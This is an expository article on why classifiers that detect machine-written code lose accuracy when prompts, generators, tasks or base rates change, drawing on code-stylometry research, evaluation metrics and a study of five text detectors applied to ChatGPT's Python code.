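# Why Detectors of Machine-Written Code Fail When Prompts, Tasks and Base Rates Change

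## How a classifier decides whether code is machine-written

A detector of machine-written code is a program that labels source code as the work of a language model or a person. Universities want to use detectors to check whether students wrote their own assignments, and companies that build on other people's software want to use them to trace where a component came from. A detector often scores above 95 per cent on code that resembles its training data, but it can do little better than chance on other code.

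Both results follow from how detectors work. A detector measures features of the finished program, with no access to how it was written, and applies a rule to them. In most cases the rule is learned from labelled examples, an approach known as classifier-based attribution. How accurate the rule remains depends on what has changed since it was fitted.

### Two programs for one task

*Hiding in Plain Sight*, by Pordanesh, Bukhari and colleagues, includes two Python solutions to a beginner's exercise that asks for the multiplication table in the form 1x1=1, 1x2=2 and so on. A person wrote one for a website that sets and checks programming problems, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the other.

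| Part of the program | Person | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Function name | `def main():` | `def print_multiplication_table():` |
| Outer loop | `for a in range(1,10):` | `for i in range(1, 10):` |
| Inner loop | `for b in range(1,10):` | `for j in range(1, 10):` |
| Output | `print("{}x{}={}".format(a,b,a*b))` | `print(f"{i}x{j}={i*j}")` |
| Last line | `return None` | `print_multiplication_table()` |

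The two programs have nearly the same syntax tree, the nested outline that a compiler or interpreter builds from code. In both, a function contains a loop, which contains another loop, which contains a print statement. They differ in style. GPT-4o gave its function a descriptive name, put a space after each comma and inserted the numbers with Python's newer f-string notation. The person called the function `main`, left no spaces after commas and used the older `format` method. Neither added a comment. Many people write code the way GPT-4o did here, so no single cue shows whether a program is machine-written, and a detector has to combine many weak ones.

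*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares human code with the output of several models, including DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT. In larger samples, it traces most of the statistical gap to identifiers, the names of variables and functions. Masking these names left a smaller structural gap.

The evidence on whitespace is less settled. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on a public collection of human and machine samples. Its most important features were average indentation, the share of blank lines and the estimated depth of the syntax tree. But in *From Tokens to Files* (2026), a simple classifier that used only whitespace scored just 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. The two results are only loosely comparable because the forest could combine indentation with its other features, but a cue that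 dominates in one collection may be weak in another.

Some cues even reverse direction:

- **Comments.** In another pair that Pordanesh and colleagues print, a function that computes a file's checksum, the person left explanatory comments and GPT-4o left none, having received an instruction to produce nothing but code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) reports the opposite tendency among hard-to-read snippets: people comment too little and models too much.
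- **Length.** *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) puts model code at 1,801 characters on average, against 552 for human answers on the question site Stack Overflow. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* the models' functions have roughly half as many lines as the human ones.
- **Complexity.** Pordanesh and colleagues counted the independent paths through each program. For GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alike, the difference from human code had one sign on functions from GitHub and the other sign on contest problems.

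Much of this comes from the human code used for comparison. Stack Overflow answers are often fragments, so almost any complete program is longer. A detector that learned from them to label long code as machine-written would apply the wrong rule to a collection where people write the longer functions.

Classifiers can also use token probabilities as a feature. A language model reads code as a sequence of tokens (words, symbols or pieces of words) and assigns each one a probability based on the tokens before it. Machine-written code tends to consist of tokens to which models assign high probabilities. *Between Lines of Code* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this with CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The gap between human and machine code was widest for whitespace and comments, and narrowest for identifiers and keywords. This seems to conflict with the finding that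 names account for most of the difference, though the studies used different models and measured predictability differently.

### From score to verdict

A detector is trained on programs known to be human-written or machine-written. Each program x is converted to a list of numbers, either handcrafted measurements such as indentation and name length or a vector from a language model such as CodeBERT, which Microsoft trained on code. A function with adjustable parameters turns those numbers into a score s(x) between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty across the programs. The penalty is −log s(x) for a machine-written program and −log(1 − s(x)) for a human-written one, so confident mistakes are penalized far more than hesitant ones.

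This procedure doesn't limit the detector to features related to authorship. If the human examples are shorter than the machine-written ones because they came from Stack Overflow, the detector will use length, since doing so lowers the penalty. A feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to who wrote the code is called a shortcut.

A zero-shot detector needs no labelled examples. The simplest kind scores code by the average log-probability that a language model gives to its tokens. More elaborate kinds alter the code slightly and measure how its probability changes. Another approach is to prompt a general-purpose language model to judge whether the code is machine-written. *AICD Bench* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the model to weigh descriptive names, uniform comments, consistent type annotations and spotless spacing against unfinished notes and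 small inconsistencies. This approach has become competitive with trained detectors. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, without any examples, ranked commits (recorded changes to a software repository) about as well as a detector trained on labelled commits.

A detector flags a program x as machine-written when its score s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold that someone has to choose. Lowering τ catches more machine-written code but also flags more human-written code. Nirob and colleagues chose the value that gave the best F1 (defined below) on labelled data set aside for the purpose. Zero-shot detectors need a threshold too. In their worked examples, Shi and colleagues used the mean score of all the snippets, which suits a collection that is about half machine-written but would suit few others.

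### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 programs, of which a language model wrote 200 and people wrote 800. Machine-written code is the positive class.

| | Flagged as machine-written | Labelled human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Human-written | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of machine-written code that the detector flags, 180/200 = 0.90. The false positive rate is the share of human-written code that it flags, 40/800 = 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged code that is machine-written, 180/220 = 0.82. Only precision depends on how many programs each class contributes, because it is calculated from a column of the table, which includes both classes, while the other two are each calculated from a single row.

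F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and is 0.86 here. It stays near the lower of the two values, so high precision cannot make up for poor recall. Macro F1 is the average of this score and the F1 for human-written code, which is 0.96 (precision 760/780, recall 760/800), giving 0.91. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that some papers use "macro F1" to mean the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The two versions can differ by as much as 0.5.

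Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 0.94 in the table, but a detector that never flagged anything would still reach 0.80. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) gives a real example of this problem. Two older detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPTSniffer, were tested on 18 human programs and 18 from each of seven generators (the language models that wrote the code), including ChatGPT, StarCoder and Code Llama. Both detectors flagged almost everything. Their accuracy was 0.50, which looks like guessing, but their F1 was 0.00 because Djire treats human-written code as the positive class. If machine-written code is the positive class, flagging everything gives a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Macro F1 is 0.33 under either convention, which is one reason to prefer it when papers disagree about which class is positive.

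All these figures are for a single threshold. Plotting recall against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the table above gives one point on it. AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written program scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one, so guessing gives 0.50. If three machine-written programs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two human-written ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the machine-written program scores higher in five of the six pairs, and AUROC is 0.83.

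A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at any threshold its users could accept. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained a detector of machine-written prose on text that GPT-3.5 had polished, then tested it on academic writing from four other families of models and from people. Its AUROC was 0.92, but with the threshold set so that it flagged only 1 per cent of human texts, its recall was 0.04.

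### How precision depends on the base rate

The base rate is the share of machine-written code among everything the detector receives. Write r for recall, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate. Out of N programs, bN are machine-written, and the detector flags rbN of those. The remaining (1 − b)N are human-written, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

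precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

For the table this gives 0.90 × 0.20 / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.18/0.22 = 0.82, as before. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) derives the same relation from the ratio of positive to negative cases. In that form, the number of correct flags for each false one is (r/f) × (b/(1 − b)), which is easy to calculate by hand. Here it is 18 × 1/4, or 4.5. If r equals f, the detector is flagging at random and its precision is b.

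A detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 has a precision of 0.95 when half the programs are machine-written, but 0.27 when 2 per cent are. Macro F1 also falls, from 0.92 to 0.69, because it depends on precision. AUROC stays the same because it is calculated only from recall and the false positive rate. Horikawa and colleagues' best detector had an AUROC of 0.859 but a precision of 0.332 in repositories where coding agents wrote 5.9 per cent of the commits.

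### What can change between training and use

A collection of labelled programs is a sample from a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the code and Y is its label, 1 for machine-written and 0 for human-written. This distribution equals P(X | Y) × P(Y), so with two classes it has three parts: the base rate P(Y = 1), the distribution of machine-written code P(X | Y = 1), and the distribution of human-written code P(X | Y = 0). A distribution shift is any difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) sorts shifts by which part changes.

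Prompt shift occurs when someone prompts the generator differently for the same kind of program. It changes only the machine-written code. Generator shift, the arrival of a model absent from the training data, also changes only the machine-written code. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) finds that Claude favours longer identifiers and ChatGPT shorter variable names, even on the same algorithmic task. Domain shift is a move to a different kind of programming task or software, which changes both human-written and machine-written code. Base-rate shift changes the proportions of human-written and machine-written code but not the code within each class.

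Recall is the probability that s(X) ≥ τ given Y = 1, and the false positive rate is the probability that s(X) ≥ τ given Y = 0. Once the scoring function and the threshold are fixed, the false positive rate depends only on human-written code.

| Shift | Machine-written code | Human-written code | Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | changes | same | same | can change | same | can change |
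| Generator | changes | same | same | can change | same | can change |
| Domain | changes | changes | same | can change | can change | can change |
| Base rate | same | same | changes | same | same | changes |

A new prompt therefore cannot make a detector flag more human-written code, but it can raise or lower recall, the share of machine-written code that the detector catches. Precision rises and falls with recall. If a prompt halved recall in the example above from 0.90 to 0.45, precision would fall from 0.82 to 0.69, although the detector would still flag the same 40 human programs. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) studies the general case in which only one class changes. Its examples include spam and malware, whose writers adapt quickly while legitimate messages and programs change slowly. The paper shows that a classifier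 can still learn when the positive class (here, machine-written code) changes arbitrarily, provided the negative class does not change and unlabelled data from both settings are available. If both classes change arbitrarily, learning is impossible without further data or assumptions.

Domain shift is closer to that harder case, and it is the shift that puts human authors at risk. When Shen and colleagues trained their text detector on nine subject areas and tested it on a tenth, using the same pool of generators throughout, it labelled most of the human writing as machine-written with high confidence. A new domain often also has a different base rate, which can reduce precision further.

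When only the base rate changes, both of a detector's error rates stay the same, but the meaning of its scores changes. If a detector is trained on equal numbers of human-written and machine-written programs, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that mix, a score of 0.9 means the odds are nine to one that a program is machine-written. Where only 2 per cent of programs are machine-written, the prior odds are 1 to 49 instead of even, and a program with the same score has about a 16 per cent chance of being machine-written.

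### Rephrased prompts and paraphrased code

The word "prompt" can refer to two parts of a request, which belong in different rows of the table. Pordanesh and colleagues build each request from a base prompt, which sets how the model should answer, and a problem description, which specifies what the program must do. Changing the base prompt is prompt shift, but changing the set of problems is domain shift because the human solutions change too.

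Paraphrasing code is different from rephrasing a prompt. A rephrased prompt makes the generator write a new program, while paraphrasing rewrites a finished program to do the same thing in different wording or structure. If only machine-written programs are paraphrased, this can change recall but not the false positive rate, as with a new prompt.

If a language model rewrites human-written programs as well as machine-written ones, someone has to decide whether the rewritten human programs count as machine-written. In a test on prose by Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased every human and machine test item, and the scoring treated all of the output as machine-written. Flagging a person's reworded essay therefore counted towards recall, though it would have been a false positive if the essay had kept its human label. González and colleagues call a change in the boundary of a class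 "concept shift", and no threshold can correct for it.

### When human code moves too

Changing the prompt leaves the false positive rate unchanged only if the threshold and the human code stay the same. Adjusting the threshold to recover lost recall raises the false positive rate. Human code also changes within a few years. Horikawa and colleagues compared human commits from 2020–21 with those from 2025–26 in 1,224 repositories and found that the later ones had longer messages and more changed lines per file, but some of those commits may contain unacknowledged AI assistance. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) finds that Python function names average 2.75 words in repositories with signs of language-model use and 2.45 in others, though it does not establish that the models caused the difference.

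This makes the false positive rate hard to measure. *From Tokens to Files* recommends testing on code that predates AI assistants, since people certainly wrote it. But if people's coding habits have changed, old code no longer represents what they write today, and a detector may partly be distinguishing old code from new. When Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector against human commits from 2023–24 instead of ones from the same period as the agents' commits, its AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.841.

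## Identifying human programmers by style: what earlier research predicted

Trained detectors take their methods from code stylometry, which identifies a program's author from naming, layout and structure. *Is This You, LLM?* (2024) credits the idea to Oman and Cook, who suggested in 1989 that each programmer has a recognisable style, or "fingerprint". Later researchers mostly used it to pick one person out of a list, with plagiarism, copyright disputes and malware in mind. A detector follows the same procedure but chooses between two labels instead of dozens or hundreds of names. Some detectors also reuse the measurements. For example, the detector by Bukhari and colleagues, which Pordanesh and colleagues tested, adapts a stylometric feature set from 2015.

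Research on human programmers found several ways to break classifiers that identify authors by their coding style before anyone applied such classifiers to language models. Those failures suggest that detectors of machine-written code should fail in similar ways.

### The contest experiment

If one person on a project writes the user interface and another writes the networking code, a classifier could separate their files perfectly by subject matter without learning anything about style. Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, avoided this by using entries to Google Code Jam, an annual contest in which everyone solves the same problems.

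Their main collection contained C++ solutions by 250 contestants to the same nine problems. The files averaged 70 lines. The researchers trained a classifier on solutions to eight of the problems, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this until each problem had served as the test. A random guess among the 250 contestants would be right 0.4 per cent of the time.

They measured three kinds of features.

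| Kind | Source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Words and symbols | How often each word occurs; how often the programmer uses `for`, `while` or `switch`; average number of parameters per function |
| Layout | Whitespace | Tabs or spaces at the start of lines; number of blank lines relative to file length; whether an opening brace gets its own line |
| Syntactic | Syntax tree | Depth of nesting; how often each kind of node occurs; how often each pair of connected nodes occurs |

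Pairs of connected nodes in the syntax tree, such as a `return` statement and the value it returns, were the most informative. Changing the indentation or deleting comments doesn't alter these pairs, because neither affects the tree.

For 250 authors this gave about 120,000 features, most of them zero in any one file. The researchers kept only features that individually carried information about the author. The information gain of a feature M is H(A) − H(A | M), where H(A) is the uncertainty (entropy) about the author and H(A | M) is the uncertainty left once M is known. This left 928 features, of which 44 per cent were syntactic, 1 per cent were layout and the rest were lexical. The researchers then used a random forest of 300 decision trees to predict the author by vote.

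| Test | Programmers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| C++, same nine problems, 2014 | 250 | 95.1% |
| C++, same nine problems, 2012 | 250 | 96.8% |
| C++, mixed problems from several years | 250 | 98.0% |
| C++, mixed problems from several years | 1,600 | 92.8% |
| Python, same nine problems, syntactic features only | 23 | 87.9% |
| Python, syntactic features only | 229 | 53.9% |

The largest earlier study covered 46 programmers and reached 67 per cent accuracy. The 2012 result is a useful check because the researchers kept the features they had selected using the 2014 entries.

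Accuracy was three percentage points higher when programmers had solved different problems than when they had all solved the same ones. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suggest that the classifier was partly recognising the problems. The gain is a small, early measurement of how much differences in task can inflate a style classifier's accuracy. For 62 programmers who had each solved 14 problems, accuracy was also higher on the harder seven (99.3 per cent) than on the easier seven (95.6 per cent), perhaps because harder problems leave more room for individual choices.

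### Templates and other shortcuts

Even when everyone solved the same problems, authors could still be identified without learning their style. Contestants are timed, and many paste a personal block of helper code into every entry, even when the problem doesn't need it. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined this habit in 1,632 C++ files from the 2017 contest, eight from each of 204 programmers. They rebuilt the method of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues and a neural network by Abuhamad and colleagues, and wrote a tool to delete unused code.

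Deleting unused code only from the test files cut the accuracy of both classifiers by 48 per cent. Deleting it from the training files as well and retraining the classifiers left accuracy only 6 per cent below its original level for the neural network and 7 per cent below for the random forest.

The first drop measures how heavily the fitted classifiers depended on the templates. The much smaller second drop shows that the remaining code still contained plenty of information about its author. The original classifiers had left most of this information unused because the templates already separated the authors.

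Pasting in a template is a real habit, so the template would help to identify the same person's next contest entry, but it would be useless for identifying code that person wrote at work. Arp and colleagues point out more generally that a correlation that is spurious in one setting can be a valid signal in another, so researchers have to define a classifier's purpose before they can say which of its features are shortcuts.

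This problem is usually called shortcut learning, a term from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), neural networks tend to learn the easiest features that are enough to classify the training data. For example, an image classifier may learn the background instead of the object.

Arp and colleagues found a similar case in the detection of Android malware. They took harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores, and a link to Google's store became one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. When both kinds came from Google's store, one method's recall fell from 0.96 to 0.85, but its accuracy fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one. Classifiers that look for security flaws in source code have the same weakness. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), a simple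 classifier scored highly using only word counts, which discard the order of the words and therefore what the program does.

A classifier can also identify programmers by their project rather than their style. Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *Authorship Attribution of Source Code* that earlier collections of open-source code usually paired each author with a single project. A classifier could therefore name the author correctly by recognising the project's libraries, vocabulary and naming rules, which the paper calls the "work context".

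Their own model identified the programmers behind 40 single-author Java projects with 98 per cent accuracy. They then built harder tests from IntelliJ IDEA, a programming tool with 500 contributors since 2004. Some tests took each developer's training and test code from different parts of the project, and others took them from different periods. In one setup, the model was 22 per cent accurate among 21 developers. This drop can't be attributed to work context alone, because the new tests also used single methods instead of whole files. But there were fewer candidates, which should have made the task easier.

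### Rewriting that preserves behaviour

Unlike prose, code can be run on a set of test cases to check whether a rewritten version still does the same thing. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, used such tests to study how much a program must change before a classifier can no longer identify its author. They again used solutions to eight problems by 204 contestants, all formatted in one style. The methods of Caliskan-Islam and of Abuhamad identified the authors with 90 and 88 per cent accuracy, respectively. An automatic search guided by the classifiers' scores then rewrote the correctly attributed files while preserving their output.

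Accuracy fell to 1 per cent. In most cases the search had changed fewer than five lines, in files that averaged 74. Among 20 programmers, it also made one person's code pass as another's in 77 per cent of attempts against the first method and 81 per cent against the second. Fifteen people who tried to tell rewritten files from originals were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

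A search that can consult the classifier finds changes that do close to the most harm possible. Undirected changes can do much less. When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the code of 20 programmers through a commercial obfuscator, which replaced the names and removed the comments and spaces, accuracy stayed at 99 per cent. A more drastic tool lowered accuracy from 96 to 67 per cent, but made the programs unreadable and nine times slower. These results show that the obfuscated code kept its author's style, but the training and test code were both obfuscated, and a classifier trained only on ordinary code might do worse. The harm depends more on which features change than on how many lines do, and a classifier that relies on layout is especially vulnerable. Quiring and colleagues trained one on layout alone, and running a standard formatting tool on the test code cut its accuracy from 27.5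 to 4.5 per cent.

People can also imitate one another's style by hand. Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018), in *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, gave 28 programmers samples of code by two contestants and asked them to edit a program by one to look like the other's work. Classifiers using the method of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, trained on 5, 20 or 50 authors, attributed 61 per cent of first attempts to the programmer being imitated. Participants did not know which features the classifiers used. After they checked their edits against the classifiers and revised them, this rose to 70 per cent, and in 80 per cent of cases the classifiers no longer identified the original author. Most participants made only local edits and did not change the algorithm.

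Simko and colleagues also asked 21 other programmers to judge who had written each sample. Forgeries fooled them 57 per cent of the time before they knew that any existed, and 24 per cent of the time after a warning. But their accuracy on genuine code also fell, from 93 to 76 per cent. Setting a detector's threshold involves the same trade-off between catching forgeries and wrongly flagging genuine work.

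### Authors outside the candidate list

Most of the accuracies so far come from closed candidate sets, in which the true author is always on the list. In an open set, the author may not be on the list, but the standard classifier still returns the highest-scoring candidate.

One remedy is to reject weak matches. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a random forest on 30 programmers and accepted an answer only if at least 15 per cent of the trees voted for it. They then tested 420 files by 30 other programmers. No answer got more than 14.7 per cent of the votes, so the rule rejected all of them. It also rejected six of 150 files by programmers in the training set, although the forest had attributed four of those six correctly.

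That margin of 0.3 percentage points was thin, and a later study suggests it might not hold for other groups of people. In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017) studied fragments of shared code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and exchange software. In their first open-set test, no fragment by an outsider got more than 23 per cent of the votes, so a threshold looked workable. After further experiments with other groupings, they concluded that this result was probably due to which programmers happened to be on the list.

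In their closed-set results, accuracy rose with the amount of code. With 106 programmers and fragments averaging 4.9 lines, accuracy was 73 per cent. When they averaged the classifier's votes over at least 15 fragments known to share an author, accuracy reached 99 per cent. Misclassified fragments averaged 3.7 lines, compared with 5.7 for correctly classified ones.

Verification is the task closest to detection, since it has two classes, one person and everybody else. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a classifier on eight solutions by one contestant and one solution by each of eight other people. They then tested it on new code by that contestant and by an outsider whose code was in neither class. Over 80 repetitions, it attributed all of the contestant's files to the contestant, along with 18 per cent of the outsider's. Eight people were too small a sample to represent everybody else.

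A detector has the same difficulty with both of its labels. Together they cover every possible program, but neither is a closed class, because the human label includes all programmers and the machine label includes all language models, even ones that did not exist when the detector was trained. *OCEAN* (2024) avoids fixed classes by comparing two pieces of code and predicting whether they share an author. This works without a list of candidates, but it requires a sample of known authorship for comparison and cannot by itself determine whether a lone program is machine-written.

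### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a general limit on how badly a classifier can do on unfamiliar data. Call the training distribution the source, S, and the distribution in use the target, T. Let ε be the share of programs that a classifier mislabels. Then for every classifier h in a class H (all random forests of a certain size, for example):

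ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The published version has one more term, which allows for estimating d from limited samples and shrinks as the samples grow.

The source error ε_S(h) is the error on data like the training data. A detector with 95 per cent accuracy on such data has a source error of 0.05.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the two distributions look to classifiers in H. Take any two of these classifiers and compare how often they disagree on source programs with how often they disagree on target programs. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs, so it lies between 0 and 2. Estimating it requires no knowledge of who wrote the code. Researchers can mix source and target programs and train a suitable classifier to say which collection each came from. If the best classifier misplaces a share e_S of source programs and e_T of target programs,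 the estimate is

d = 2(1 − e_S − e_T)

When the two collections look alike, the classifier can only guess, so the two shares add up to 1 and d is 0. When the classifier separates them perfectly, d is 2.

The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best joint classifier, the one in H that minimizes ε_S + ε_T. If models write the longer programs in the source and people write the longer ones in the target, and every classifier in H only compares length with a threshold, then none can do well on both distributions and λ is large. A richer class might contain a rule that combines length with other features and works on both, making λ small, but training on the source alone may not find that rule. Some error is unavoidable in any class if people and models sometimes write identical programs. Measuring λ requires labelled code from the target, which users of a detector often lack.

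The proof is short. Let h* be the best joint classifier.

1. If h mislabels a target program, then either h* mislabels it too or h and h* disagree about it. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source.
3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

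Adding these up gives ε_S(h) + ½d + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms are λ.

Suppose a detector has a source error of 0.05 and λ is 0.06. If a classifier used to separate the two collections misplaces 40 per cent of each, then d is 0.4 and the detector's target error is at most 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.31. If it misplaces only 5 per cent of each, d is 1.8 and the limit is 1.01, which rules nothing out because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

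A detector may still work when the divergence is large, because the divergence depends on the pair of classifiers whose rate of disagreement changes most, and that pair need not include the detector. For example, a detector that uses only variable names might be moved to a kind of software with longer files and different libraries. Another classifier could tell the old files from the new ones almost perfectly, so d would be near 2. But if people and models still name variables as they did before, the detector will make no more mistakes than it used to. A large divergence therefore means that the detector could fail, and only a test on labelled target code can show whether it does. A small divergence is more informative, because if λ is also small, the error must stay low.

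### A generator has many styles

Attribution research assumes that an author's habits persist, and there is some evidence that they do. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a classifier on 25 contestants' entries from 2012 and tested it on one entry by each from 2014. It identified the right author 96 per cent of the time.

A generator has no habits of this kind that hold for every request. Its style depends on the prompt. The distribution of its code is a mixture:

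P(X | Y = 1) = Σ w(p) P(X | p)

Here p is a prompt and w(p) is the share of the generator's code written in response to it. Training data collected with a single prompt are a sample from one component of this mixture. *Discriminating Human-authored from ChatGPT-Generated Code Via Discernable Feature Analysis* (2023), an early study, acknowledges that its conclusions are limited to ChatGPT's general style because its samples were generated without specific instructions. Code written in response to a very different prompt might differ from a detector's training data as much as code by a new author would, even though the generator is the same.

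How much this matters depends on how far the components overlap. Participants in Simko and colleagues' experiment had to study another person's code and edit by hand, while a generator can attempt a new style on request. A change of prompt could therefore reduce detection accuracy more than anything in the attribution experiments. But if most of a model's stylistic habits persist whatever the request, a new prompt will make little difference. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) extends the idea of a fingerprint to language models, which makes sense only if some habits persist. Experiments on human authors can't show how many do, because they contain nothing equivalent to a prompt.

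### Predictions for detectors

The table lists what the attribution results imply for detectors. The prediction about prompts is the least certain because it rests mainly on the mixture argument.

| Condition | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of task or software | The largest falls in performance, including more errors on human-written code | New prompts for the same tasks do more damage |
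| New prompt, same tasks | Recall falls most for detectors trained on a single prompt | Training on varied prompts brings no benefit |
| Shortcut removed | A large fall if removed from test code only, with most of the loss recovered by retraining | Retraining recovers little |
| Paraphrased code | Rewriting aimed at a particular detector does far more damage than general rewriting | General rewriting does equal damage |
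| Generator absent from training | The detector labels some of its code human-written, often with high confidence | Low confidence reliably marks unfamiliar generators |
| Short or simple programs | More errors than on long or difficult ones | Error rates do not depend on length or difficulty |

A detector's accuracy can sometimes show that a change of prompt doesn't fully explain its failure. In the notation of the precision formula, the detector's overall error is b(1 − r) + (1 − b)f. Changing the prompt changes only the machine-written code, so at a fixed threshold it affects only r. In a test with equal numbers of human-written and machine-written programs and a false positive rate of 0.05, accuracy therefore can't fall below 0.475, even if recall drops to zero. If accuracy is lower than that, the detector must also be making more mistakes on human-written code. This limit doesn't apply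 to a new kind of task, which can change the human-written code and so raise f.

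## Five text detectors tested on thirteen variants of ChatGPT's Python code

In 2023, a teacher who suspected that ChatGPT had written a student's program had few tools other than detectors designed for prose. In *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code*, Pan, Shin and colleagues (2024) tested five of these detectors on Python programs and varied how ChatGPT produced its code.

The researchers collected 5,069 programming problems, each with a Python solution labelled as human-written. Most came from two datasets on the data-sharing site Kaggle: 3,264 general coding problems and 1,725 from the practice site LeetCode. The other 80 were interview questions from an educational website. ChatGPT solved all the problems, and the researchers then made twelve more versions of its solutions by changing either the prompt or the finished code. They compared every version with the same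 human solutions, so half of each test set was machine-written.

Two of the detectors, GPTZero and Sapling, are commercial services. GPT-2 Detector is a classifier trained on text from GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. GLTR (Giant Language Model Test Room) checks how highly a model such as GPT-2 ranks each word among its predictions. DetectGPT is a zero-shot detector that works by altering a passage slightly. A program counted as flagged if its score was above 0.5.

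Pan and colleagues treat human code as the positive class. All the figures below treat machine-written code as the positive class, so recall here is the paper's "true negative rate", and the false positive rate is one minus its "true positive rate".

### Eight new prompts and four edits

Eight of the twelve changes were to the prompt, so ChatGPT wrote new programs. The other four were edits to the programs it had written for the baseline prompt.

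One of the new prompts changed only the wording of the request, by deleting stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of") from the problem descriptions. The other seven changed what ChatGPT had to produce. One told it to mimic a human, one told it to leave out comments, and two asked for longer or shorter functions. Three asked for tests, which are extra code that runs a program and checks its answers.

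Three of the edits replaced variable names, function names or both with single letters. The fourth inserted five snippets of dead code, which does not affect the program's result.

The table gives each detector's recall, the percentage of ChatGPT's programs that it flagged.

| Version | GPTZero | GPT-2 Detector | DetectGPT | GLTR | Sapling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.2 | 9.6 | 70.3 | 36.2 | 73.3 |
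| **New prompts** | | | | | |
| Stopwords removed | 0.5 | 8.8 | 64.9 | 34.1 | 71.3 |
| Mimic a human | 0.5 | 8.0 | 63.9 | 32.2 | 72.8 |
| No comments | 0.1 | 9.0 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 73.2 |
| Add assertion tests | 0.1 | 3.0 | 50.3 | 75.4 | 60.7 |
| Add test cases | 0.3 | 4.5 | 49.7 | 73.8 | 68.8 |
| Add unit tests | 0.5 | 5.3 | 71.4 | 89.3 | 73.9 |
| Longer functions | 0.1 | 6.9 | 79.4 | 42.9 | 75.9 |
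| Shorter functions | 0.0 | 7.9 | 76.4 | 35.8 | 73.4 |
| **Edits to finished code** | | | | | |
| Single-letter variable names | 2.9 | 11.4 | 71.9 | 33.6 | 84.8 |
| Single-letter function names | 0.2 | 10.7 | 78.2 | 34.4 | 77.4 |
| Both kinds of name | 0.2 | 13.8 | 75.7 | 33.0 | 88.4 |
| Dead code added | 17.2 | 7.2 | 56.5 | 65.0 | 82.8 |

### Accuracy was near chance from the start

Recall alone makes Sapling and DetectGPT look fairly good on the baseline, but both also flagged most of the human code.

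| Detector | Recall, baseline | False positive rate, baseline | Accuracy, baseline | Most accuracy a new prompt could remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0.16% | 0.73% | 49.7% | 0.1 points |
| GPT-2 Detector | 9.6% | 8.7% | 50.4% | 4.8 points |
| GLTR | 36.2% | 35.4% | 50.4% | 18.1 points |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 72.4% | 48.9% | 35.1 points |
| Sapling | 73.3% | 52.2% | 60.6% | 36.7 points |

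Four of the five detectors flagged human and machine-written code at almost the same rate. Their accuracy was therefore close to 50 per cent, whether they flagged almost nothing, like GPTZero, or most programs, like DetectGPT. Judging by its percentages, GPTZero flagged about 8 of ChatGPT's programs and 37 of the human ones, so a program it flagged was more than four times as likely to be a person's work as ChatGPT's. Sapling did better than chance, but its precision was only 58 per cent, even though half the programs were machine-written.

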